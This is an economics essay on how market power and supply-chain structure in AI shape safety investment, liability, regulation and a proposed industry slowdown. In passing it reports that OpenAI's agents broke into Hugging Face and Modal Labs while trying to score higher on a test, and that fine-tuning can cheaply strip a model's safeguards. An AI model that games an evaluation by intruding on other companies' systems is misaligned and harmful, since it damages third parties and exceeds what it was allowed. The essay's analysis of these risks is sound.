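Each firm aims for a total of

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

where λ is the cost of a unit of its own training and A is the profit it gains when its cost per unit falls by one dollar. The firm subtracts what the developer has already provided and pays for the rest. If the developer has provided more than the target, the firm adds nothing.

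### What competition does to the firms' investment

Competition between user firms affects safety through A. When one travel agency makes its chatbot more reliable, it saves money on errors and also wins customers from other agencies. Those customers are a gain to the agency but a loss to its rivals, so a group trying to maximize the industry's total profit would ignore them. With m firms, A is larger than the value such a group would use by a factor of

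[2 + γ(m − 2)]/(2 − γ),

where γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With four firms and γ at 0.5, a firm gains twice as much from a cost saving as the industry does.

The table applies Tsoy's formulas with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, for the case where the firms still do some of the training. A value of 100 is the level that two competing firms would choose.

| Number of firms | What each firm chooses | Best for industry profit | Best for profit and consumers together |
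|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 4 | 87 | 62 | 93 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

Tsoy concludes that competition generally leads user firms to invest more than the level that maximizes industry profit. That is true in every row, but each firm invests less as rivals join because it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. So a travel agency's customers may not get a safer chatbot when more agencies open. As products become more alike, each firm's investment first falls and then rises.

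With ten firms, each invests slightly more than the level in the last column. That level leaves out any harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for, so exceeding it doesn't show that they invest too much in safety.

### The developer's share

The developer trains the model once and every user firm benefits, so its return on safety grows with the number of customers. How much of that return it keeps depends on its bargaining power φ, the share of each firm's gain that it gets in negotiations. While the firms are still doing some training themselves, the developer chooses

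n = (m × φ × ρ × λ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

if it charges a subscription, where λₚ is its own cost per unit of training. It never goes below the baseline of 1. Suppose it has ten customers and half of the bargaining power, training costs it the same as it costs them, and ρ is 0.5. It then provides 6.25 units, although 25 would maximize the industry's profit. If it charges by the token and γ is again 0.5, it provides only 4.1. A token fee makes each firm less competitive against its rivals, so the firm will pay the developer less in total.

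In this example the final products are just as safe despite the shortfall, because the user firms make up the difference with their own training. This is wasteful, since ten firms each pay for work the developer could have done once. They would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but they negotiate separately, after the developer has chosen how much to do.

When the developer provides so much that the firms stop training, a different formula applies:

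n = (m × φ × ρ × β × b × A/λₚ)^(1/(1 + ρβ)).

The developer's choice then sets the safety of every product, so any shortfall reaches the public. This is more likely when the developer has many customers or when adding safety training is expensive for each of them. A small application maker that buys tokens and writes a few instructions is probably in this position.

Tsoy argues that competing developers and open-weight models would lower access fees without changing these investment levels. That seems right only if each developer keeps the same number of customers. If two developers split the ten firms equally, the formula gives 1.6 units of safety training per developer instead of 6.25.

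The theory covers ordinary errors that become rarer with more training, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that the user firms are alike, that AI lowers their costs only modestly, and that no firm drives another out of business by adopting it. These last assumptions fit travel agencies with chatbots better than software companies, whose work AI has changed much more. The firms respond to safety only to the extent that accidents cost them something, which usually requires their customers to notice.

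### Safety that buyers can't see

If buyers in the running example notice only a fraction r of any safety improvement before they buy, a single owner chooses s = 80r/(4 − r²). When buyers notice half of the improvement, safety falls from 26.7 to 10.7, and when they notice none, the owner doesn't invest in safety.

Rare failures are especially hard for a buyer to detect. If a model leaks data once in 100,000 requests, a bank that tries 10,000 requests has a 90% chance of seeing no leak. For a model that leaks a tenth as often, the chance is 99%. The bank would usually see no difference between the two models, so it would have no reason to pay more for the safer one.

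A developer may still invest in safety to protect its reputation. Suppose it earns 1,600 dollars a year and could save 700 by neglecting safety, but its customers would find out within a year and leave. It would then lose more than it saved. This incentive depends on customers finding out about the neglect. It also depends on the same markups that make AI more expensive, because a developer that sells at cost has no future profit to lose.

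Outside tests can give buyers information they couldn't produce themselves. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One of their tests used 41 security flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model was well behind the leading American models at hacking, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Few companies choosing a model could have run such a test before signing a contract.

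### Safety that makes a model less useful

Safety can also make a product less useful to buyers. If each dollar's worth of safety reduces the product's usefulness by 50 cents, buyers will pay only 50 cents more for the product, and the single owner again chooses 10.7. If the loss in usefulness is greater than the value of the added safety, each further improvement in safety lowers the price buyers will pay.

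Moonshot made a choice of this kind with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model became steadily better at breaking into software as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in two stages of training, removed that material from both, and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot also trained a similar version that kept the security material and tested both on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with up to three attempts per task. The version with the material succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released model on 81.0%, so the released model failed twice as often. But the previous model had succeeded on only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so removing the material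 undid only about a sixth of the increase.

The limited reduction still fits Moonshot's stated aim not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with a model anyone can download (Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered Kimi would have beaten the 85.7% scored by an open-weight model from rival DeepSeek, but the released version does not. An attacker can use DeepSeek's model instead, so the public benefit is probably small for now.

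Most customers would notice little difference. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These scores don't show how the removal affected ordinary coding, because they compare K3.1 Pro with other companies' models and not with the unfiltered Kimi. Customers who look for flaws in their own software did lose something useful. Moonshot itself argues that open models help such defenders.

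Hardly any customer gains from buying a model that is worse at hacking, since this mostly protects other people. Moonshot would also struggle to charge for reducing the model's hacking ability. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company put the model on Hugging Face in early November, so others can run it without buying from Moonshot. Moonshot's motive for the change is more likely to be concern about misuse or pressure from governments than extra revenue. The week before the announcement, China had proposed restricting exports of AI hacking tools.

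### Do business customers pay more for safer models?

The same release included an improvement that customers could reasonably pay for. On Moonshot's test of factual accuracy, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% in K3 to 8.3% in K3.1 Pro. A law firm checking 1,000 claims as difficult as those in the test would have 151 fewer errors to correct. If each correction costs $2 of a lawyer's time, the firm saves $302. Moonshot chose hard prompts, so the saving on everyday work would be smaller. But the firm can repeat the test on its own documents, which makes accuracy much easier to sell than protection against a rare leak.

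Savings like these show what a firm should be willing to pay, which may differ from what it does pay. Tsoy assumes that user firms will pay for safety but doesn't measure how much. Market prices give some indirect evidence. Fewer errors and better data protection could explain part of the tenfold premium for closed models that Demirer and colleagues found, but so could customer support or familiarity.

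Anthropic's success with business customers is just as hard to interpret. It promotes itself as a safety-focused company, but its lead in coding could also explain its sales. Brookings found that large companies used Chinese open-weight models less than startups did. Greater concern about security could explain this difference, but so could slower purchasing departments and worries about politics.

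An open-weight model has the same abilities whichever company hosts it, so comparing hosts' prices can help show how much customers value safety. If customers consistently paid more to a host that promised stronger protection for their data, and its service was no faster or more reliable, the price difference would be a fair measure of what that protection is worth to them. A developer could measure demand for other kinds of safety by offering one model with and without an optional safeguard, at different prices, and counting how many customers pay for the safeguard.

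## Investment in safety that protects third parties

A developer can charge for safety that its buyers value, but safety that protects outsiders brings in much less revenue. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's customers had little reason to pay to prevent this, because the damage fell on other companies.

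### Why no layer earns the full return

Suppose that in the running example each unit of safety prevents one dollar of harm to outsiders for every unit of the service sold, and that buyers don't care about it. A safety level of s still costs s² dollars. A single owner that sells 40 units could choose a level of 20, which would spare outsiders 800 dollars of harm at a cost of 400. It chooses zero because it would pay the 400 dollars and earn nothing in return. Two separate monopolists also choose zero.

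Merging the two firms can make outsiders worse off. It removes the second markup, which had limited sales of a harmful product as a tax would. The price falls from 80 to 60 dollars and sales double from 20 units to 40, so the harm doubles too. Profit and consumer surplus together rise by 1,000 dollars, or 50 dollars for each extra unit. If each unit does more than 50 dollars of harm to outsiders, society loses from the merger even though the firms and their customers gain.

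Common ownership strengthens the incentive to invest in safety when the harm would fall on another part of the same company. For example, Google would bear some of the harm if an application built on Gemini attacked its cloud business. Developers also have some reason to avoid harming strangers, because doing so brings bad publicity, lawsuits and the threat of new rules. But a public backlash also hurts their rivals, and no developer has reason to take that part of the damage into account.

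Safety investment can be worth far more to the public than to the company making it. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person. By the same arithmetic, a measure that cut the risk from AI by one in 10,000 would be worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion in total, which is 20 times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. These figures don't measure how much safety work would be needed to achieve such a reduction.

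### A safety minimum that lowers safety

A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from the model's developer, from the firm that adapts the model, or from both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) compares these choices in a theory later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In this theory, a general-purpose developer first brings the technology to safety level g, and a specialist, such as a maker of medical software, then raises it to a final level s. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two firms share.

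In the paper's simplest case, with its profits multiplied by 1,000 to give dollars, revenue is 1,000s and each firm gets half. Each firm's cost rises with the square of what it adds, so their profits are

Developer: 500s − 1,000g²

Specialist: 500s − 1,000(s − g)².

The specialist adds 0.25, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer expects this and also provides 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 187.50 dollars.

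Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the firms were already achieving. If the developer provides nothing, the specialist has to do all the work. That costs it $240.10 and leaves it a profit of $4.90, so it stays in business, while the developer earns $245. The rule has lowered safety and moved almost all of the profit to the developer.

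The table adds other minimums, using the same formulas.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Developer provides | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 187.50 | 187.50 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 190 | 45.60 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 245 | 4.90 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 125 | 312.50 |
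| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 250 | 250 |

A minimum of 0.38 lowers safety by almost a quarter, which is more than a minimum of 0.49 does. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by continuing to contribute. A minimum of 1 for the specialist alone raises safety, but it leaves the specialist with no profit, and a small mistake in setting it could drive the specialist out of the market.

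Letting the firms renegotiate their revenue shares doesn't solve the problem. In one version, they learn of the 0.49 minimum and then agree on the split that maximizes their joint profit. The developer gets 88% of the revenue and does half of the work, and final safety is still 0.49. That deal is hard to believe because the specialist earns nothing, but Laufer and colleagues find that the minimum can also backfire in simulations with more even-handed bargaining.

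### When both firms gain from a rule

With minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and both firms earn a third more than without regulation. They could have chosen these levels voluntarily, but neither could trust the other to do so. If the developer provided 0.5, the specialist would earn $312.50 by adding only 0.25, compared with $250 by adding the promised 0.5. The developer expects this, so it provides less itself. Regulation acts here as a commitment device, something that makes a promise believable.

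A single owner of both firms would choose a safety level of 1 without any rule, so integration solves this problem. But the owner would still ignore outsiders' losses, because they don't reduce either firm's profit. If each unit of safety also saved outsiders 1,000 dollars, the best level would be 2, but the owner would still choose 1.

Laufer and colleagues extend the game to firms that invest in both safety and performance, and prove that at least one weak safety minimum will backfire whenever an unregulated market would reward some investment in each. A rule that applies only to the developer does not backfire. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the danger to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while requiring nothing of their suppliers. He also says that the theory does not measure the effect of any existing law.

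The result assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. That is plausible for wrong answers about medicines, which a specialist can catch with its own tests. It is much less plausible for a model that can write malicious software, since few application makers could remove that ability. In that case, a rule for specialists would fail because they couldn't comply, and the developer would have to act if it wanted to keep selling to them.

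The game also assumes that the specialist can only add safety. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe research in which fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards cheaply, and sometimes by accident, when the developer used harmless data. A rule for model developers alone can therefore fail as well. Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will have to make upstream developers guard against such changes, and may need to regulate downstream developers that can still create unacceptable risks.

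### Who should pay for an accident

Liability gives firms a reason to protect outsiders but lets them decide how. If a firm in the chain must compensate victims in full, the harm becomes one of its business costs. In theory it doesn't matter which firm is liable, as long as all of them can pay and can contract freely with each other. The idea goes back to Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960).

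Suppose each unit in the running example causes 10 dollars of harm. If the developer is liable, it raises its wholesale price from 60 to 65 dollars. If the application maker is liable, the developer lowers its wholesale price to 55 dollars, because its customer now has another cost to cover. Users pay 82.50 dollars in both cases, and each firm earns the same profit.

The same reasoning applies to preventing accidents. Suppose the developer could prevent 100 dollars of harm for 30 dollars and the application maker could do so for 50. The developer would spend the 30 dollars if it were liable. If the application maker were liable instead, it would do better to pay the developer, say, 40 dollars than to spend 50 itself, so the developer would prevent the harm in either case.

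Many application makers are too small to compensate the victims of a serious accident, which Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper of that name. Suppose an application maker has $1 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000, but the firm's expected loss is only $10,000 because it can't lose more than its $1 million. If the developer could remove the risk for $100,000, the application maker wouldn't pay for the fix, but a developer that was liable for the harm and able to cover it would.

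Even a large developer can't pay for a catastrophe. At $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths would come to $1 trillion, more than twice Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February 2026. When the possible harm is that large, rules that apply before an accident have to replace liability.

An application maker that pays for safer training usually can't check whether the developer did it, and the developer usually can't check the application maker's testing and human review. Making one firm liable leaves the other with little reason to be careful. Splitting the damages equally gives each firm only half the incentive it should have, just as sharing revenue does in Laufer and colleagues' game. Victims also have trouble finding out who was at fault. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) connects this to the "many hands" problem, in which so many people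 contribute to a system that blame is easy to shift or lose. Vertical integration at least gives victims a single firm to sue.

**Indemnity clauses.** In an indemnity clause, one firm promises to cover another's liability. If the small application maker above indemnified the developer, the promise would be worth at most $1 million, and the developer would still have reason to prevent the accident. An indemnity from a large bank is more dangerous because the bank could pay the whole $50 million. The developer would then lose nothing by being careless, and the bank couldn't see the carelessness. Bargaining power decides which firm gives the indemnity, and the weaker firm isn't necessarily the one that can prevent the harm.

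### The law in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it protects passersby as well as customers. If a defective model makes an application defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either the application maker or the model's developer, and no contract can remove that right.

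For the harms the directive covers, this largely solves the problem of small firms that can't pay. The directive also helps with hidden care, because courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when the technology makes proof too difficult. Indemnity clauses still have effect, since the company that pays the victim can try to recover the money from another firm in the chain.

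The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it to recover the cost of the break-in. The directive also exempts free, open-source software that someone supplies outside a business, though a company that builds such software into a product is responsible for the result. A separate EU proposal on liability for negligent use of AI would have filled some of the gaps, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

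The EU's AI Act relies mainly on duties and fines, not compensation. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to the companies that build on them. Developers whose models pose what the act calls systemic risk must also test them and protect them from theft. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers in August 2026. Makers of high-risk applications have their own duties, which were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone most of them until at least December 2027.

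Because the upstream rules come first, they avoid the trap in Laufer and colleagues' theory. A gap is more likely in the middle of the supply chain, among companies that modify a model. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expects the general-purpose rules to cover very few of these companies. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest treating a company as the developer of a new model if its changes used more than a third of the original training compute. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of that compute, so a company could remove a model's safeguards and stay far below the threshold.

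In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs seem to be the kind of case it is meant to cover. If "unintended" excludes harm that a user causes on purpose, the clause would do little about criminals who use a model for hacking.

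Putting liability on developers makes sense because they can usually pay more than their customers. But an application maker that gives an agent too much access to other people's systems should bear some of the liability too, or it will have little reason to stop. A developer that could identify careless customers could charge them more.

### Do high margins pay for safety?

One argument for tolerating market power is that a company with high margins can afford safety research and can delay a risky product, while a company that barely covers its costs may not survive a delay. The counterargument is that a protected company has less reason to care about safety, because its customers cannot switch to a competitor after an accident.

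The first argument conflates two kinds of protection, high margins and a lack of rivals. A high margin makes each lost customer more expensive. Suppose a developer with $100 million in monthly revenue delays its next model, and a tenth of its customers leave. It loses $6 million a month in gross profit if its gross margin is 60%, and $2 million if its margin is 20%. A developer has room to delay when its customers have few rivals to switch to, and such a developer may or may not have a high margin.

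*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to win, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

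In this theory, giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra money can make AGI safer because they spend enough of it on safety. Above a critical number of firms, it makes AGI more dangerous. Firms then race even though they expect to lose from AGI on average, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part (Dziuda, quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). High margins would therefore help pay for safety in a concentrated market but pay for the race in a crowded one. This result about incentives has no data behind it, and the critical number is unknown.

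The argument that firms protected from competition don't care about safety is stronger for safety that customers value. If a model leaks a customer's files, the customer can switch to a competitor. Customers rarely leave a developer for harming strangers, so monopoly removes little pressure to prevent such harm. It may even add pressure, because a sole developer bears the whole cost of any regulation that follows an accident. If new rules would cost the industry $10 billion, a sole developer would expect to pay all of it, while each of ten equal developers would expect to pay $1 billion, though neither figure includes the harm to the victims.

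The evidence from AI companies is thin. OpenAI spent far more than it earned in 2025, yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced it to pause training. Nvidia has by far the highest margin among the companies compared earlier, but it doesn't train or deploy the models that do most of the harm. In the subscription example, what Nvidia keeps could pay for a lot of safety research, but it has little commercial reason to do any. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, and most such efforts are voluntary. The number of plans is a poor measure of how much developers spend on safety.

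On balance, the number of close rivals seems to affect safety investment more than the margin does, and neither gives a developer an incentive that comes close to matching the harm it could cause.

### The proposal to slow down together

Several people at the leading developers said in 2026 that competition was stopping them from being as careful as they wanted. In July, more than 1,200 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). In a later post, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until there were shared safety standards.

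Competing labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. Suppose two labs could each delay a model for three months of testing. Each delay lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt both labs, and this reduction in risk is worth $60 million to each. A lab that delays alone loses $100 million of business to its rival, but if both delay, each loses only $20 million.

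| | Rival delays | Rival doesn't delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lab delays | +$100 million | −$40 million |
| Lab doesn't delay | +$160 million | 0 |

A lab earns more by not delaying, whatever its rival does. So neither lab delays and both end up with zero, although each could have had $100 million if both had delayed.

On September 12, Amodei published an essay proposing that the labs agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from the US and other democratic governments. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Amodei also wanted each lab to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including offices and company laptops, and committed Anthropic to this regardless of what others did. Altman said OpenAI would follow (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*,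 2026).

Outside evaluators matter because a promise to go slowly is hard to check. Without them, a lab could keep training in secret and collect the larger payoff. They are also the part of the plan that a lab can adopt alone. Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR this kind of access in October, according to its own *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026).

#### The antitrust suit

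Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

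The complaint has some economic merit. If a delayed model would have been worth an extra $5 a month to each subscriber, a three-month delay costs each of them $15. An agreement to slow down could also be profitable for reasons unrelated to safety, because developers that earn most of their revenue from recent models could all spend less on replacing them. Subscribers would bear the cost of the delay, while much of any safety benefit would go to people who don't subscribe.

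American antitrust law has little room for weighing one group against the other. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and said such a judgment was for Congress. The AI companies may have a better defense on the facts. The subscribers must prove an agreement, and four executives publicly supporting the same idea on the same day may not amount to one.

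Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. The subscribers say they don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. A government standard would meet that objection and also solve the prisoner's dilemma.

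#### The administration's response

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". His administration called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics had been expected to say the same about Amodei's June call for mandatory testing (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

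The suspicion is reasonable, because the cost of complying with safety rules is partly fixed. A $50 million test would be 0.3% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter, but half the annual revenue of a startup the size of Windsurf. But companies that want to be safer also have a reason to ask for rules. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a rule that binds both partners stops the specialist from leaving too much of the safety work to the developer. In the theory of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a common rule relieves rivals of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace with each other. Neither benefit depends on keeping anyone out of the market. The design of a rule is better evidence of whether it would exclude competitors than the motives of the companies that support it. A standard that applies only to the most capable models, with the government paying for the tests, would be a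 poor way to keep out startups.

On September 29, companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, and six of them have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Auditors can make it harder for companies to break a promise secretly, but they don't remove the gain from racing if the promise doesn't cover the speed of development.

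An American agreement would also leave out China. The best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the closed leaders, so American labs could lose their lead if they alone paused for longer than that. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the race between the two countries as a contest in which moving first is so valuable that both speed up despite the risk of catastrophe. Amodei thinks the two sides could most easily agree to ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be much harder to agree on, though he argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage".

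### Suppliers as enforcers

A rule for AI developers is easier to enforce if they all depend on a few suppliers. In 1986, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman used the word "gatekeepers" for firms that can prevent wrongdoing by withholding their cooperation. Nvidia, TSMC and the large cloud companies could be gatekeepers if they refused to supply developers that had failed a safety audit. A government would then have to supervise a handful of suppliers, either instead of a growing number of developers or in addition to them.

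Suppliers would normally lose money by refusing a sale. Nvidia earns $22,500 on a $30,000 chip at a 75% margin, and it has no commercial reason to give that up to protect third parties. In a shortage, though, another customer will buy the same chip, so turning a customer away costs the supplier almost nothing, whether it does so to enforce a safety rule or to shut out a rival.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing to developers whose models compete with their own, so the main danger is that any of them could use a safety rule as a pretext for refusing a rival. Restricted releases of powerful models raise the same suspicion. Suppliers that agreed among themselves on whom to refuse could also face an antitrust suit like the one against the labs. It would be safer for an outside body to run the audits and publish the criteria, so that the supplier only had to check for a valid certificate.

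Suppliers also know too little to judge safety. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses, but not whether the resulting model would help someone attack a hospital. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' theory, limits on computing can backfire because a firm with few rivals may cut spending on both safety and speed.

Competition among chip suppliers would gradually weaken this kind of enforcement. When Google and Amazon sell chips alongside Nvidia, developers get more choice and better terms, but a developer that has failed an audit also has more suppliers to try. TSMC still packages about 90% of the most advanced chips, so a government could move the check upstream to TSMC. But TSMC deals with chip designers, not the developers who will use the chips, and it has no control over a chip once it has been sold.

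## Rules on access, mergers and prices, and their effect on safety

Governments could respond to market power in AI by capping prices, promoting competition among application makers, subsidizing computing or making it easier to switch suppliers. They could also break up integrated firms, review mergers or require suppliers to treat customers alike. A rule that reduces successive markups along the supply chain may still worsen access or weaken the incentive to invest in safety.

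### Price caps

A cap on the model developer's price reduces both the stacked markup and the developer's reward for safety. In the earlier example, a monopoly developer sells to a monopoly application maker, and a safety level of s costs the developer s² dollars and raises what every buyer is willing to pay by s dollars. If a regulator caps the wholesale price at w, the application maker buys (100 + s − w)/2 units. Another unit of safety then earns the developer only (w − 20)/2 dollars, so the developer chooses s = (w − 20)/4.

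| Cap on the developer's price | Safety | Price to users | Units sold | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 88.57 | 22.9 | 261 |
| 40 | 5 | 72.50 | 32.5 | 528 |
| 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 800 |
| 40, plus 1 dollar per unit of safety | 15 | 85 | 30 | 450 |

Users gain from both flat caps even though the service becomes less safe. Outsiders may not gain, because the firms sell more units and each unit may do more harm. A cap that rises with safety makes the service safer than it would be with no cap and still leaves users better off, but the regulator needs a measure of safety that the developer can't manipulate.

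A price cap can also lead the developer to give its rivals worse service, or to raise its access fee if the cap covers only the usage fee, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model.

Besanson's *The Inference Bottleneck* describes cost-based prices as simple and verifiable but rejects them because they would reduce innovation. Verifying them looks harder than that, because developers don't publish their cost per token, and that cost changes with the amount of spare capacity.

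### Competition among application makers, or subsidies

Qian and colleagues use their economic model of one AI provider and two competing firms, such as makers of legal assistants, to compare policies aimed at the firms that buy an AI model. Each firm pays the provider to fine-tune the AI model on the firm's own data, and pays again for inference whenever a customer uses the product. The provider sets both prices, then the firms choose how much data to use, and finally the firms set the prices of their products.

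Each unit of data adds one unit of quality. With numbers scaled to resemble the running example, the first firm sells

100 − p₁ − t(p₁ − p₂) + V₁ + u(V₁ − V₂)

units, where p is a firm's price and V is the data it uses. The strength of price competition is t, and the strength of quality competition is u. Using V units of data costs the provider cV² in computing and the firm dV² in data preparation.

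A rule that makes firms show their full price up front raises t. Action against false claims about quality, such as the FTC's case against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer", raises u. A subsidy pays part of the provider's computing cost.

The table applies the model's formulas with d = 0.55 and u = 0.5. Low computing costs mean c = 0.1, and high computing costs mean c = 1.9. More price competition means t rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the subsidy covers half of the computing cost.

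| Computing cost | Policy | Data used per firm | Price | Consumer surplus | Provider's profit | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 55.3 | 94.18 | 3,741 | 6,117 | 711 |
| Low | More price competition | 47.9 | 89.58 | 3,404 | 5,834 | 816 |
| Low | Subsidy | 60.9 | 96.40 | 4,165 | 6,454 | 766 |
| High | None | 12.9 | 77.33 | 1,263 | 3,554 | 566 |
| High | More price competition | 12.2 | 75.00 | 1,387 | 3,724 | 564 |
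| High | Subsidy | 21.6 | 80.80 | 1,666 | 4,082 | 556 |

Price competition makes firms fine-tune less. This hurts users when computing is cheap, because firms would otherwise fine-tune a lot. Quality falls by 7.4 while the price falls by only 4.6. When computing is expensive, firms would do little fine-tuning anyway, so users gain from the lower price.

The subsidy raises consumer surplus in both cases, but Qian and colleagues call it cost-effective only if that gain exceeds the public money spent. With low costs, users gain 424 and the government spends 371. With high costs, users gain about 400 and the government spends 888, because each extra unit of data is expensive.

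Expensive data preparation has the same effect as expensive computing. The dividing line for each policy depends on c + 2d, where c reflects computing costs and d reflects data preparation costs. Data costs count twice because the provider has to lower its fine-tuning price on every unit by the cost of preparing the last unit of data.

Quality competition always helps users. Doubling u from 0.25 to 0.5 raises consumer surplus from 2,630 to 3,741 when computing costs are low and from 1,157 to 1,263 when they are high. The provider also gains, but each firm's profit falls from 940 to 711 with low costs and from 616 to 566 with high costs, because the two firms spend more to keep up with each other. Price competition can instead raise the firms' profits, because it leads the provider to charge less for fine-tuning.

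The formulas also imply, though Qian and colleagues don't mention it, that the provider's profit and consumer surplus always rise and fall together, because both depend only on the number of units sold. A provider that lobbied for one of these policies would therefore also be acting in users' interests, which is rarely true of rules on access.

The paper's practical advice partly contradicts its results. It recommends subsidies for fields such as health care, where data are costly to prepare, but its propositions favor price competition there. Its test for subsidies is also strict because it ignores profits. In the high-cost case, users and all three firms together gain about 910, slightly more than the 888 spent. A country that imports its models would have good reason, though, to ignore the provider's share of that gain.

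Beijing offers 100 million yuan a year in computing subsidies and covers up to 30% of a firm's costs, while Shenzhen offers 500 million and covers up to 50%. Officials have to check that the computing bills are real and that the work is new. In a chip shortage, much of the money may simply raise the price of computing for everyone else.

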